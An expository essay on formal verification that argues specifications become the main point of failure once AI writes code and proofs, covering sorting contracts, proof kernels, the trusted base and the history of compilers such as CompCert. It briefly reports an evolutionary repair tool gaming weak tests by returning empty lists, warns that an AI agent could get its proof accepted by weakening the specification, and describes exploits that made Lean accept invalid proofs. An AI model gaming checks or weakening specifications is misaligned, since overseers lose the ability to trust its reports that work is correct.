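# Specification quality as the binding constraint when AI does the implementation

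## Specifications, implementations and proof

A specification defines what a system must do, and under what assumptions, but leaves open how the system does it. The implementation is the code or circuit that should satisfy the specification. If a company orders a program to put its customer records in alphabetical order, the order is a loose specification, and the code that sorts the records is the implementation. A formal specification is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so a machine can check the implementation against it for every possible input, which testing cannot do.

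For decades such checking took too much labor for ordinary software. *Prediction*, by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI systems now write both code and proofs, and the labor required is falling. Kleppmann and several other researchers expect writing the specification to become the hard part.

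Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the implementation satisfies the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people want. In 1984, Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which course slides from UC Irvine repeat: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" NASA advises its projects to keep asking the second question throughout the design, since early corrections cost less.

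Verification checks a program against its specification, which a machine can do because both are written down. Validation checks whether the specification matches what someone wants. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online program-proof textbook *Software Foundations*, explains that nobody can prove a specification is the right one, because the requirement is informal and exists in someone's mind.

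### What a sorting function must do

A sorting function receives a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3, 3]. An obvious specification is "the output is in order". A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order.

GenProg repairs programs by simulated evolution, favouring the variants that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as being in order.

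Adding "and of the same length as the input" rules out the empty list, but a list of zeros still passes because the specification doesn't relate the output's values to the input's. *Case Study*, a tutorial for the verification language F\*, instead requires the input and output to have the same members, a condition it calls "intentionally a bit weak". Membership ignores repetition, so a function may drop one of the two 3s. Requiring the same length as well doesn't fix this, because the function can repeat another value in place of the missing 3.

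| Specification of the output | A wrong output it admits for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| In order | [] |
| In order, same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same members | [1, 3] |
| In order, same length, same members | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, a permutation of the input | none |

A permutation contains every value exactly as many times as the input does. For a list of plain numbers, only the correct output meets the last specification.

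The specification still leaves a lot open. A function that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order satisfies the specification, but for twenty numbers it may need more than two quintillion attempts. The textbook chapter explicitly sets efficiency aside. Stability is also open when the program sorts records by one field. Under UT Austin's *specifications for a sorting program*, records with equal keys may come out in either order, so someone who sorts invoices by date and then by customer may lose the date order within each customer.

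A specification can also miss side effects, since a function can return the correct list and still delete a file. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has separate clauses for what a method may modify and why it terminates (Dafny quick reference). Some code must keep its running time from revealing secrets. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) describes an encryption library that passes every test while its timing varies with the bits of the key. A proof rules this out only if the specification requires constant time.

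### Preconditions and postconditions

Programmers usually write the specification of a single function in two parts. The precondition is what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition is what the code promises will hold afterwards. Sorting integers needs no precondition, since any list will do. One of its parts does need one. Insertion sort, a simple method, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a list that is already in order. The helper that does the placing works only on an ordered list. In Dafny the two contracts look like this:

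```
method Insert(x: int, s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
  ensures  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures  multiset(r) == multiset(s) + multiset{x}

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures  multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that, for any two positions in the list `s`, the number at the earlier position is no larger than the number at the later one. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition. A multiset is a collection that ignores order and counts repeats, so the last line of each contract is the permutation requirement. Callers of `Insert` must supply an ordered list. If a caller outside the verified code doesn't, the proof gives no assurance about the result.

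A precondition or postcondition can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI writes specifications, illustrates this with binary search, which looks for a value in an ordered list. A precondition that requires strictly increasing numbers excludes valid lists with repeated values, while one that checks only the list's length allows unordered lists. A postcondition that doesn't allow the answer "not found" rejects correct code. If the task is to find the first occurrence, a postcondition that omits this requirement accepts code that returns a later one.

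### What a proof checker does

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs in which a person or an AI states a theorem and builds a proof of it. For the sorting function, the theorem is that, for every list, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. Nobody can try every list, so the proof uses induction. It shows that the claim holds for the empty list, then that if the claim holds for one list, it still holds after one more element is added. The second step relies on the helper keeping an ordered list ordered when it inserts an element, and on it neither losing nor duplicating anything.

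The proof's author may find these steps by any means. Small programs called tactics search for much of the argument. According to the Rocq manual, tactics build a "proof term", a complete record of the argument in a small core language, and a component called the kernel checks that record against fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the tactics. The part that everyone relies on should stay small however large the rest grows, a principle the manual calls the de Bruijn criterion.

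Suppose an AI writes a helper that drops a number when the list already contains an equal one. The claim that inserting loses nothing is then false, so no series of valid steps can prove it, and the kernel stops at the first invalid step. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann is therefore relaxed about models that hallucinate proofs, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

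In Dafny, by contrast, the programmer writes the code, the contract and some hints, and the tool turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an external solver, according to lecture slides for Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*. This is more convenient, but the user has to trust both the translator and the solver, which are large programs. Dafny's introductory guide says that the tool proves the code matches its annotations, assuming the annotations are correct.

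Kernels have bugs as well. In July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traces this to a missing check in the kernel (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). An outdated version of an independent checker accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. De Moura and colleagues pushed a fix an hour after receiving a simplified version of the bug. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which Claude had written and proved consistent under close human supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A false proof now has to get past several separately written programs, so it is reasonable to treat a proof that passes them all as valid.

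No kernel checks whether the theorem is the one people meant. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians Lean, shows a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles without errors. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is worse when the code states something true but different from the intended theorem, because a proof of it can pass the check. Of 290 AI-generated mathematics results that OpenAI released with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

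### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it accepts every input–output pair that people want, and complete if it rejects all others. A specification with both properties accepts exactly what people want. An incomplete specification is also called underspecified. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is sound but badly incomplete.

These definitions follow Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), and *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) uses the terms the same way. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) swap the two terms, calling a specification sound if it admits only correct behaviour. "Sound but incomplete" can therefore describe opposite failures in different papers.

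Verification tends to expose unsound specifications. If "smaller or equal" is changed to "smaller" in the postcondition of `Sort`, the specification rejects [1, 3, 3]. No program can then satisfy it on the input [3, 1, 3], so the proof never succeeds, which prompts someone to investigate. An incomplete specification gives no such signal, because correct code and some incorrect code both satisfy it, and the tool reports success for both. In the extreme case, the check is vacuous. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that a postcondition which every method satisfies will always pass. A precondition that no input can meet has the same effect.

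Incomplete specifications can pass expert review. Lahiri discusses one that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it even when the arrays share elements. An automated test found the fault by altering correct outputs and counting how many of the altered ones the specification rejected. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it by requiring the result to include every shared element.

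A theorem about working software has a similar gap. At the organisation that develops Lean, Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input under a gibibyte. De Moura is right to emphasise this strong result, but the theorem doesn't show that the code produces the zlib format. A "compressor" that left its input unchanged, with a matching "decompressor", would also satisfy it. The evidence about the format comes from elsewhere, including the library's existing tests, which the Lean version passed.

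The Software Foundations chapter sets one partial remedy as an exercise: state the requirement in two independent ways and prove them equivalent. A mistake then goes undetected only if both statements contain it. A requirement that the specification's author never thought of will be missing from both, and the equivalence proof will still succeed.

### Tests and prompts as specifications

Most software has no formal specification. Its tests serve as a partial one, fixing the right answer for some inputs and leaving all others open. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives two tests for a sorting function, on [1, 3, 2] and [1, 0, -5]. A program that stores those two answers and returns an empty list for everything else passes both. The article then recommends a stronger method, property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random lists and checks a general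 property of each output, such as that each element is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes this check too, however many lists the tool generates.

A prompt is an informal specification. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects every repeated number to be removed entirely, leaving [1, 3, 4]. A human programmer might ask which result is wanted, but a language model typically picks the common reading and returns code that looks right whichever one the user meant. "Sort these records" leaves at least as much open, including which field to sort by.

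### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to establish what it is meant to establish. It includes the specification, the checker, the tools around the checker and the environment assumptions. These assumptions are claims about hardware, networks, users or other software that the proof relies on but does not prove. For example, a proof about the sorting function may assume that the memory returns what the program stored there and that no other program alters the list during the sort.

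The trusted base can grow unintentionally. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, notes that a proof about a Lean program requires trusting only the kernel, but relying on the compiled program to behave as proved also requires trusting the compiler. Some proofs also run compiled code as a step. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits used such a step to exploit a bug outside the kernel and make Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. Lean's printed list of the axioms behind the result included an extra one, which showed that the proof depended on the compiler.

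The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones and prescribes its strictest procedure for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a separate tool rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that exact statement. This procedure still depends on five assumptions: that Lean's logic is sound, that the comparison tool works, that the isolation holds, that no bug affects every checker at once, and that the human made no error in the statement. More software can strengthen most of these assumptions, but it does little to rule out an error in the human's statement.

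*SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, includes a small example of an incomplete specification. The specification required a function to return a fallback text when a date overflows but did not state which text, so code that returned the wrong text passed verification. The verifier could not show whether the wording mattered, because that depended on what the people who reported the issue needed.

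When AI writes the implementation and its proof, and a machine rejects invalid proofs, do human-written specifications and the assumptions around them become the main point of failure? If so, can people who will never read the code check a specification well enough to find its errors?

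## The argument and the main objections

The case for expecting specifications to become the main point of failure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI makes code and proofs cheap.
2. A proof checker catches every departure of the code from its specification.
3. No checker can compare a specification with an intention that nobody has written down.
4. So, as AI-written code and proofs spread, a growing share of the remaining failures will lie in the specification.

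Kleppmann argues that for most software, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of a proof like seL4's. Users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for proofs. Kleppmann expected AI to reverse this calculation, and by November 2026 much of that had happened. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for a single verification project. Keles guesses that if AI has multiplied the volume of software by ten, it has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand.

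Earlier in the year, some proofs were still hard for AI to produce. Miryung Kim of UCLA described a trial in a keynote at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in which an AI agent tried to prove 72 properties of data-processing programs, all of which people can prove. The agent proved 10 unaided and 26 when it started from ready-made proof skeletons (Kim, 2026, *Happiness U-Curve*).

The point about unwritten intentions is much older than AI coding. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) began an attack on program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how someone offering a precise definition of logical correctness to replace his vague intuition would show that the two are the same. Lahiri applies the point to AI. He uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically turning a user's informal request into checkable specifications, and he considers validating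 those specifications the central bottleneck because only the user can say whether they are right.

Kim claims more broadly that validation becomes the bottleneck whenever AI makes creation easy. A tool can run a program on millions of random inputs and detect every crash, but to detect a wrong answer it needs a specification of the right one. Kleppmann is the least worried of the three. Writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, so he counts it as progress if specification becomes the hard part. He expects engineering culture to hold verification back for longer than the technology will.

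### Older versions of the argument

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

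Smith's reason is that a program and its specification describe the world through the same simplified model. A proof shows that the two descriptions agree with each other, not that either matches the world. In this case, the model left out the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

He also showed how a specification can miss its author's intention even when it doesn't depend on anything in the outside world. Suppose a program must factor a number C, and the specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and it has a valid proof that it meets the specification. The author adds that neither number may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14, also with a valid proof.

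Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, came to a similar view from software practice. He thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build, and that even perfect verification could establish only that a program meets its specification. People often cite him for the modern argument, but he considered design and testing hard too, and only writing out a finished design easy. AI agents now do much of the design as well, so the boundary between easy and hard work is no longer where Brooks drew it.

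The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988 and claimed that program verification is impossible in principle. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* recounts the dispute. Fetzer held that mathematical proof applies to abstract things such as algorithms, but a running program is a physical process, which people can know about only through experience and never with certainty. Three verification researchers replied that his argument would rule out all physical science, and that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter.

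*Fetzer*, a mailing-list post by Ladkin (2019), gives a shorter refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step, so proofs about real programs are possible. This validly answers the claim that such proofs are impossible, but the proof is vacuous and gives no reason to trust the program. Fetzer later said he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which leaves little of his original claim.

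Barwise thought mathematical models of programs and computers are better than most models in applied mathematics, because people built these machines and understand them well. If so, the weak point is the model of everything outside the computer, where the 1960 mistake was.

### World, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this gap a precise form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). On her own website, Zave sums up the paper's lesson: for requirements, the environment is the only thing that matters. The environment is the part of the real world relevant to the project, as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* puts it. The relation is:

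```
W, S ⊢ R
```

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the environment. S is the specification of the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, says S should contain enough for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. W is the domain knowledge, the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, including the environment assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together.

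Smith once saw a tractor stuck halfway across an intersection when the cross-light turned green, because the lights had not allowed for anything so slow. With invented numbers, for an intersection that takes 20 metres to clear, the case looks like this:

- **R:** The cross-light never turns green while a vehicle from the main road is still in the intersection.
- **S:** After the main light turns red, the controller keeps the cross-light red for at least 4 seconds.
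- **W:** No vehicle enters on red, and every vehicle crosses at 5 metres per second or faster.

The last vehicle enters no later than the moment the main light turns red. At 5 metres per second it needs 4 seconds to clear the intersection, and the cross-light stays red for that long, so R follows. An AI can write the controller, and a checker can confirm that it satisfies S on every run.

Then a tractor enters the intersection at 2.5 metres per second, just before the light changes. Four seconds later it has covered 10 metres and the cross-light turns green. The proof that the controller satisfies S is still valid, and so is the deduction of R from W and S, but R fails because W was false. The engineers can change S by adding a longer wait or a sensor that detects vehicles in the intersection, or they can make W true by banning slow vehicles from the road.

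The Thule alarm has the same structure. People wanted an alarm only for an attack (R), the system raised one for certain radar echoes (S), and its designers assumed that only missiles would produce those echoes (W).

If people write R and W formally too, a machine can check whether S is strong enough to ensure R, as well as checking the code. It would reject a wait of 3 seconds. But it can't find out how fast tractors drive, or whether the town also wants pedestrians to have time to cross.

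### Three senses of "binding constraint"

A binding constraint is the step whose improvement would most help the whole process. Someone who calls specification the binding constraint may mean that it causes most of the failures, that it takes most of the time, or that it limits how far anyone can trust the result. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

Brooks supplied the arithmetic for the time saved. If implementation is a fraction *p* of the work and comes to take no time, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is ten times as fast if implementation was nine-tenths of the work, but only twice as fast if it was half. The remaining work then takes all the time, so specification and validation limit the speed almost by definition, even if nobody makes a mistake in them. Kim's claim is mainly about this limit on speed.

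Trust works differently, because checking the code better can't make up for a wrong specification. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the specification or its environment assumptions are seriously wrong, and an independent 1 percent chance that the code departs from the specification. The chance that both are right is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent. If a proof cuts the risk of wrong code to one in a million, that chance rises to just under 95 percent, and no better checker can raise it above 95 percent. Lahiri is mostly worried about this limit.

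The share of failures is the easiest of the three to misread. In an invented example, a system has 10 implementation faults, 3 specification faults and 1 fault in the environment assumptions. AI and a proof checker remove 95 percent of the implementation faults but none of the others. People then build ten times as much software because it has become cheap.

| | Implementation | Specification | Environment | Total | Specification's share |
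|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 21% |
| With AI and proof | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 67% |
| Ten times as much software | 5 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 67% |

The specification's share of faults triples even though the number of specification faults stays the same, because the system has about a third as many faults as before. A report that specifications now cause two-thirds of failures could therefore be good news. With ten times as much software, each system is still better than it was, but there are three times as many faults in total, 30 of them in specifications. The total exceeds the original 14 faults once the volume of software has grown a little more than threefold.

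The share depends on the starting figures. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, says errors are at least as common in specifications as in implementations, though it gives no data. If a system started with 10 faults of each kind, the specification share would rise from 48 to 87 percent. The number of specification faults may also change. Smith observed that trying to prove a program correct forces people to spell out their model, which often exposes mistakes. If that reduced the specification faults from 3 to 1, their share would be 40 percent. If people with ten times as many systems to specify took less care and left 6 faults in each, it would be 80 percent.

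Part of the shift also comes from relabeling errors. Most engineers would call the wrong fallback text in the *SWE-Proof* example a coding bug if there were no formal specification, but when there is one, the same error counts as a gap in the specification. The tractor example is just as ambiguous, since an engineer could blame either the assumption about speed or a specification that didn't require a sensor.

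### Most software has no specification to get right

Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the contract research company Galois, has worked on proofs for parsers, cryptography and protocols, among other things (Dodds, 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*). He doubts that the success of proofs in such areas will spread to most software. According to Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article based on a talk from late 2024, the successful cases are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which have mathematically clean specifications and a clear boundary with the outside. Their designers and users broadly agree on what they should do, and that changes little over time. Dodds considers such systems a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

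He argues that nobody has a coherent formal specification for a web browser, and that there is reason to think nobody can write one. When he asked clients for a specification of a large system, some gave him two slides and others 7,000 pages of prose. When his team found that a system contradicted its documents, the client might answer that the difference didn't matter, or that they had changed that part six months earlier.

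Even PDF, which has a well-maintained public standard and many implementations, is hard to specify. People blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs malformed files, each slightly differently. The company Galois spent several years on a formal specification of the format in a project for DARPA, the US defense research agency. It could not say whether most files in a large collection were good or bad, and its specification doesn't match how real PDF readers behave or how people think they should behave.

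Dodds is right that this limits the argument. Without a specification, a checker has nothing to compare the code with, so the 10 implementation faults in the table don't fall to 0.5, and the software still depends on testing and review. But he agrees with Kleppmann and Lahiri about where the difficulty ends up. If proofs become easy to produce, he expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want."

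People can also specify part of a system. The Rust compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language makes no memory errors, so a browser can have this property without anyone defining what a browser is. Keles would drop the term "formally verified software" and have people name the property they proved and everything the proof relies on. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the seat, because designers have guidelines and tastes for the seat but no formula.

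Some of the missing specifications would also serve many users. The *Communications of the ACM* piece estimates that a core set of 8 to 10, for components such as operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and databases, would take 100 to 120 person-years. That is little work for components that so much other software depends on, but the core set wouldn't help with the browser.

### A detailed specification may amount to code

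If a specification has to settle every detail, writing it may take as much work as programming and produce as many mistakes. Smith described formal specifications as "very much like programs" and said that they also have bugs. Brooks quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who said that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. Parnas argued that in most cases someone has to specify the method of solution, not only the problem.

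How far this holds depends on the task. A specification can be short when it is much easier to describe a right answer than to find one. The two-line postcondition for `Sort` covers every correct sorting method, from insertion sort to code tuned for one processor. In Smith's example of milk delivery, the specification requires one delivery to each store by the shortest total route, while the program has to compute every turn. For payroll, however, someone has to state every rate and every exception, so the specification will be nearly as long as the program. Brooks accepted sorting and some differential equations as exceptions to Parnas's rule, but doubted that the same would be true of ordinary software.

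Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which the specification is the program. AI agents translate the prose standard for a network protocol into a special-purpose language, and a verified tool turns the result into a parser in C or Rust. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 formats. The generated code is free of memory errors, but if the agents misdescribe a format, the parser will contain the mistake. Compilers earlier moved programmers' mistakes from machine code into source code in the same way.

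Where the objection holds, it supports the prediction that errors will concentrate in whatever people still write or approve. It counts more against the hope that a specification will be shorter than the code, so that people could check it instead.

### Specifications that change during the work

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer disputed the view that a specification should be finished before implementation begins, arguing that the two have to proceed together. In *Specification and Transformation* (1984), their colleague Martin Feather described the group's attempt to turn specifications into programs step by step with a machine's help. He wrote that the process could not be fully automatic, partly because trying to implement a specification can suggest changes to it. This can happen even with sorting, where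 a programmer who decides to keep the list in a fixed block of memory discovers that the function needs a precondition on the list's length.

Brooks also thought that clients could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes for them to try.

Both points count against writing a specification, handing it over and collecting the finished program. They also suggest that AI can ease the problem. If a prototype takes an hour instead of three months, a client can try ten of them and will notice much sooner that the invoices come out in the wrong order. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, does something similar with single functions. A model generates several candidate programs from one request, and the tool looks for inputs on which their outputs differ and shows those to the user. For a request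 to find the elements that two lists share, the user has to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has specified that the result contains no repeats, perhaps without having thought about it before.

Trying out versions reveals only the problems that come up during the trial. The prototypes Brooks describes usually leave out exceptions and invalid inputs. A demonstration at Thule with the moon below the horizon would not have revealed the problem the moon caused. Smith adds that a simulation is no substitute for real use, because its builders base it on the same kind of model as the program, so it leaves out whatever the model leaves out.

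If a specification changes along the way, someone also needs to control the changes. Smith wrote that when a proof fails, people almost always adjust both the program and the specification until the two agree. An AI agent allowed to do the same can get its proof accepted by weakening the specification, so a person has to review every change it makes to the specification.

### AI as the author of the specification

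AI also writes specifications, though their quality varies. Kleppmann expects agents to translate between formal and natural language, and he thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable.

Smith's example of a refrigerator shows how much AI could help. A buyer specifies the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but doesn't think to say that the refrigerator must not weigh a ton or fling projectiles when the door opens. Smith thought nobody could write down everything they want. People who read a contract fill the gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked. Current models have a good deal of it, so a model drafting the specification can easily add limits on weight and noise, and it may list more unstated wishes than a busy engineer would.

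However, general knowledge doesn't reveal what a particular buyer wants. Using the same model to write both the specification and the code adds a risk. If it misreads an ambiguous request such as "remove duplicates", the specification, the code and the proof will agree, but the user will get the wrong program.

Kim's answer is to check each AI-generated property in two ways. One such property is that a whole dataset has at least as many records as any of its parts. One agent tries to prove the property for a mathematical model of the system, and another tests it on the real system. If the first agent proves a property but the real system violates it, the model doesn't match the system. Kim describes a new authorization system whose core logic engineers had formally verified. A team still used about 80 hand-written checks to test whether the assumptions held where the system met other software.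 The team found problems, and engineers fixed them all before the release.

Tests of this kind can expose a false W, but they cannot show that a true, proved and tested property is the one the user cared about. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, doubts that a technical solution such as a new language can help much, because whether a specification serves its purpose depends on the world outside the program. When AI drafts the specification, a person still has to approve it, and that approval is only as reliable as the person's ability to recognise a subtly wrong specification.

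## What happened when compilers automated coding

Compilers automated an earlier layer of implementation. A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions for a processor. The source code serves as a specification for those instructions because it leaves open which part of the processor holds each number and in what order many of the steps run. If automating one layer moves the errors into the layer above, we should see this in the seventy-year history of compilers.

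### FORTRAN as "automatic programming"

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote machine instructions or short codes that stood for them. Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that programming and debugging accounted for as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. That cost was a main reason he proposed FORTRAN to IBM in late 1953. In 1954, the team predicted that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging.

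People in computing already called such systems "automatic programming". To many programmers in 1954, the term meant little more than writing a short name for an operation instead of its number. Some promoters claimed that their systems had "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user". Backus writes that, on closer inspection, these systems did clerical tasks, had many exceptions, and were hard to use. He later used the phrase for FORTRAN, as the title of a paper on its performance, *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958).

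IBM's primer for FORTRAN programmers was frank about what the system left to people: someone still had to tell the 704, IBM's computer, how to find the answer. A user who wanted a root of the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 couldn't simply ask for one. In later FORTRAN notation, the user had to write:

```
ROOT = (-B + SQRT(B**2 - 4.0*A*C)) / (2.0*A)
```

The compiler chooses the instructions and storage locations, which prevents the mistakes programmers make when they do this by hand. But if the programmer leaves `*C` out of the quadratic formula, the compiler translates the wrong formula just as accurately. It also can't detect that the programmer needed the other root.

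Parnas called "automatic programming" a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language. By his account, the phrase described a system in the 1940s in which the programmer wrote a code such as CLA and the machine punched the right holes in a paper tape. With FORTRAN, the programmer wrote a formula instead. Each time, what had been a specification for a human coder became the program, and mistakes in it became programming bugs.

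In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra credits high-level languages with turning many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. Machine code has almost no redundancy, so nearly any slip in it still produces a valid instruction.

FORTRAN's designers saw implementation, rather than specification, as the hard part. Backus recalls that they treated the language as a simple prelude to the real problem, which was building a compiler whose output would run almost as fast as hand-written code. They solved that problem, but Backus still thought that far more powerful languages would have been in use if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently. This suggests that implementation could become the binding constraint again at each new level of abstraction.

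### How often compilers get the translation wrong

In everyday software, compilers introduce a negligible number of bugs compared with those already in the source code, according to the manual for CompCert, a C compiler described below. The manual gives no figures, but if it is right, most errors did end up in the layer that people write.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-year search for the errors that remained in the translation. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates a random C program that prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. They compile the program with several compilers, run each version and compare the checksums. If two versions print 7 and a third prints 9, the third compiler is probably wrong, and nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The method works only if each program has exactly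 one meaning, so much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined and the 52 where it lets the compiler choose.

The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. They found 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers, and GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. For example, a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of 1 and 255, so the program treated 1 as larger.

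Such errors were rare by the end of the study. In a run of a million random programs, the newest GCC produced wrong code at a rate of 0.0054 percent and the newest LLVM at 0.0002 percent. Those rates make the compilers look slightly more reliable than they were, because their developers had already fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found.

Most of the GCC bugs were in the optimisers, which rewrite code to make it faster. The most common cause of the bugs was a faulty test of whether a rewrite was safe. Yang and colleagues thought program verifiers could not have caught such bugs, because nobody had written down precisely what the rewrites were supposed to preserve.

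### What CompCert's proof covers

CompCert's developers did write it down. The compiler is meant for life-critical software, and its main theorem, proved in Rocq, runs roughly as follows:

> For every source program S, if the compiler turns S into code C without reporting an error, then C's observable behaviour improves on one of the behaviours that S allows.

The phrase "one of" is needed because C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression. "Improves on" covers source programs with undefined behaviour, which the compiled code need not reproduce. If the source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled code behaves as the source prescribes. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states the theorem with that condition.

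Observable behaviour includes input, output and whether the program ends normally, but it excludes running time and memory use. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an encryption routine written to take the same time for every key will still do so after compilation. It also does not cover the separate programs that prepare the source text beforehand and turn the assembly code into a binary file afterwards. About 90 percent of the compiler's own algorithms have proofs, including every optimisation.

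Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end, which reads the source and prepares it for translation. One made CompCert treat −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits the processor reserves for it. The model didn't include that limit, so the proof succeeded. The assembler, the program that produces the binary, rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

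Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisers, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs in that part. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could no longer make the development version produce wrong code.

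This strongly supports the premise that a proof removes the faults it covers, and more weakly supports the conclusion that specifications cause the remaining faults. All eight bugs were in the trusted base, but six were ordinary coding mistakes in unproved parts, and only the two PowerPC bugs came from a faulty specification.

Later bugs follow the same pattern. Monniaux and Boulmé found none in the proved parts, and most were in the unproved code that expands and prints the final assembly instructions. One variant of CompCert emitted "and" in place of a rarely used "nand" instruction. Systematic testing would catch many such mistakes, but Monniaux and Boulmé think academics worry too much about exotic weaknesses in the proof tools.

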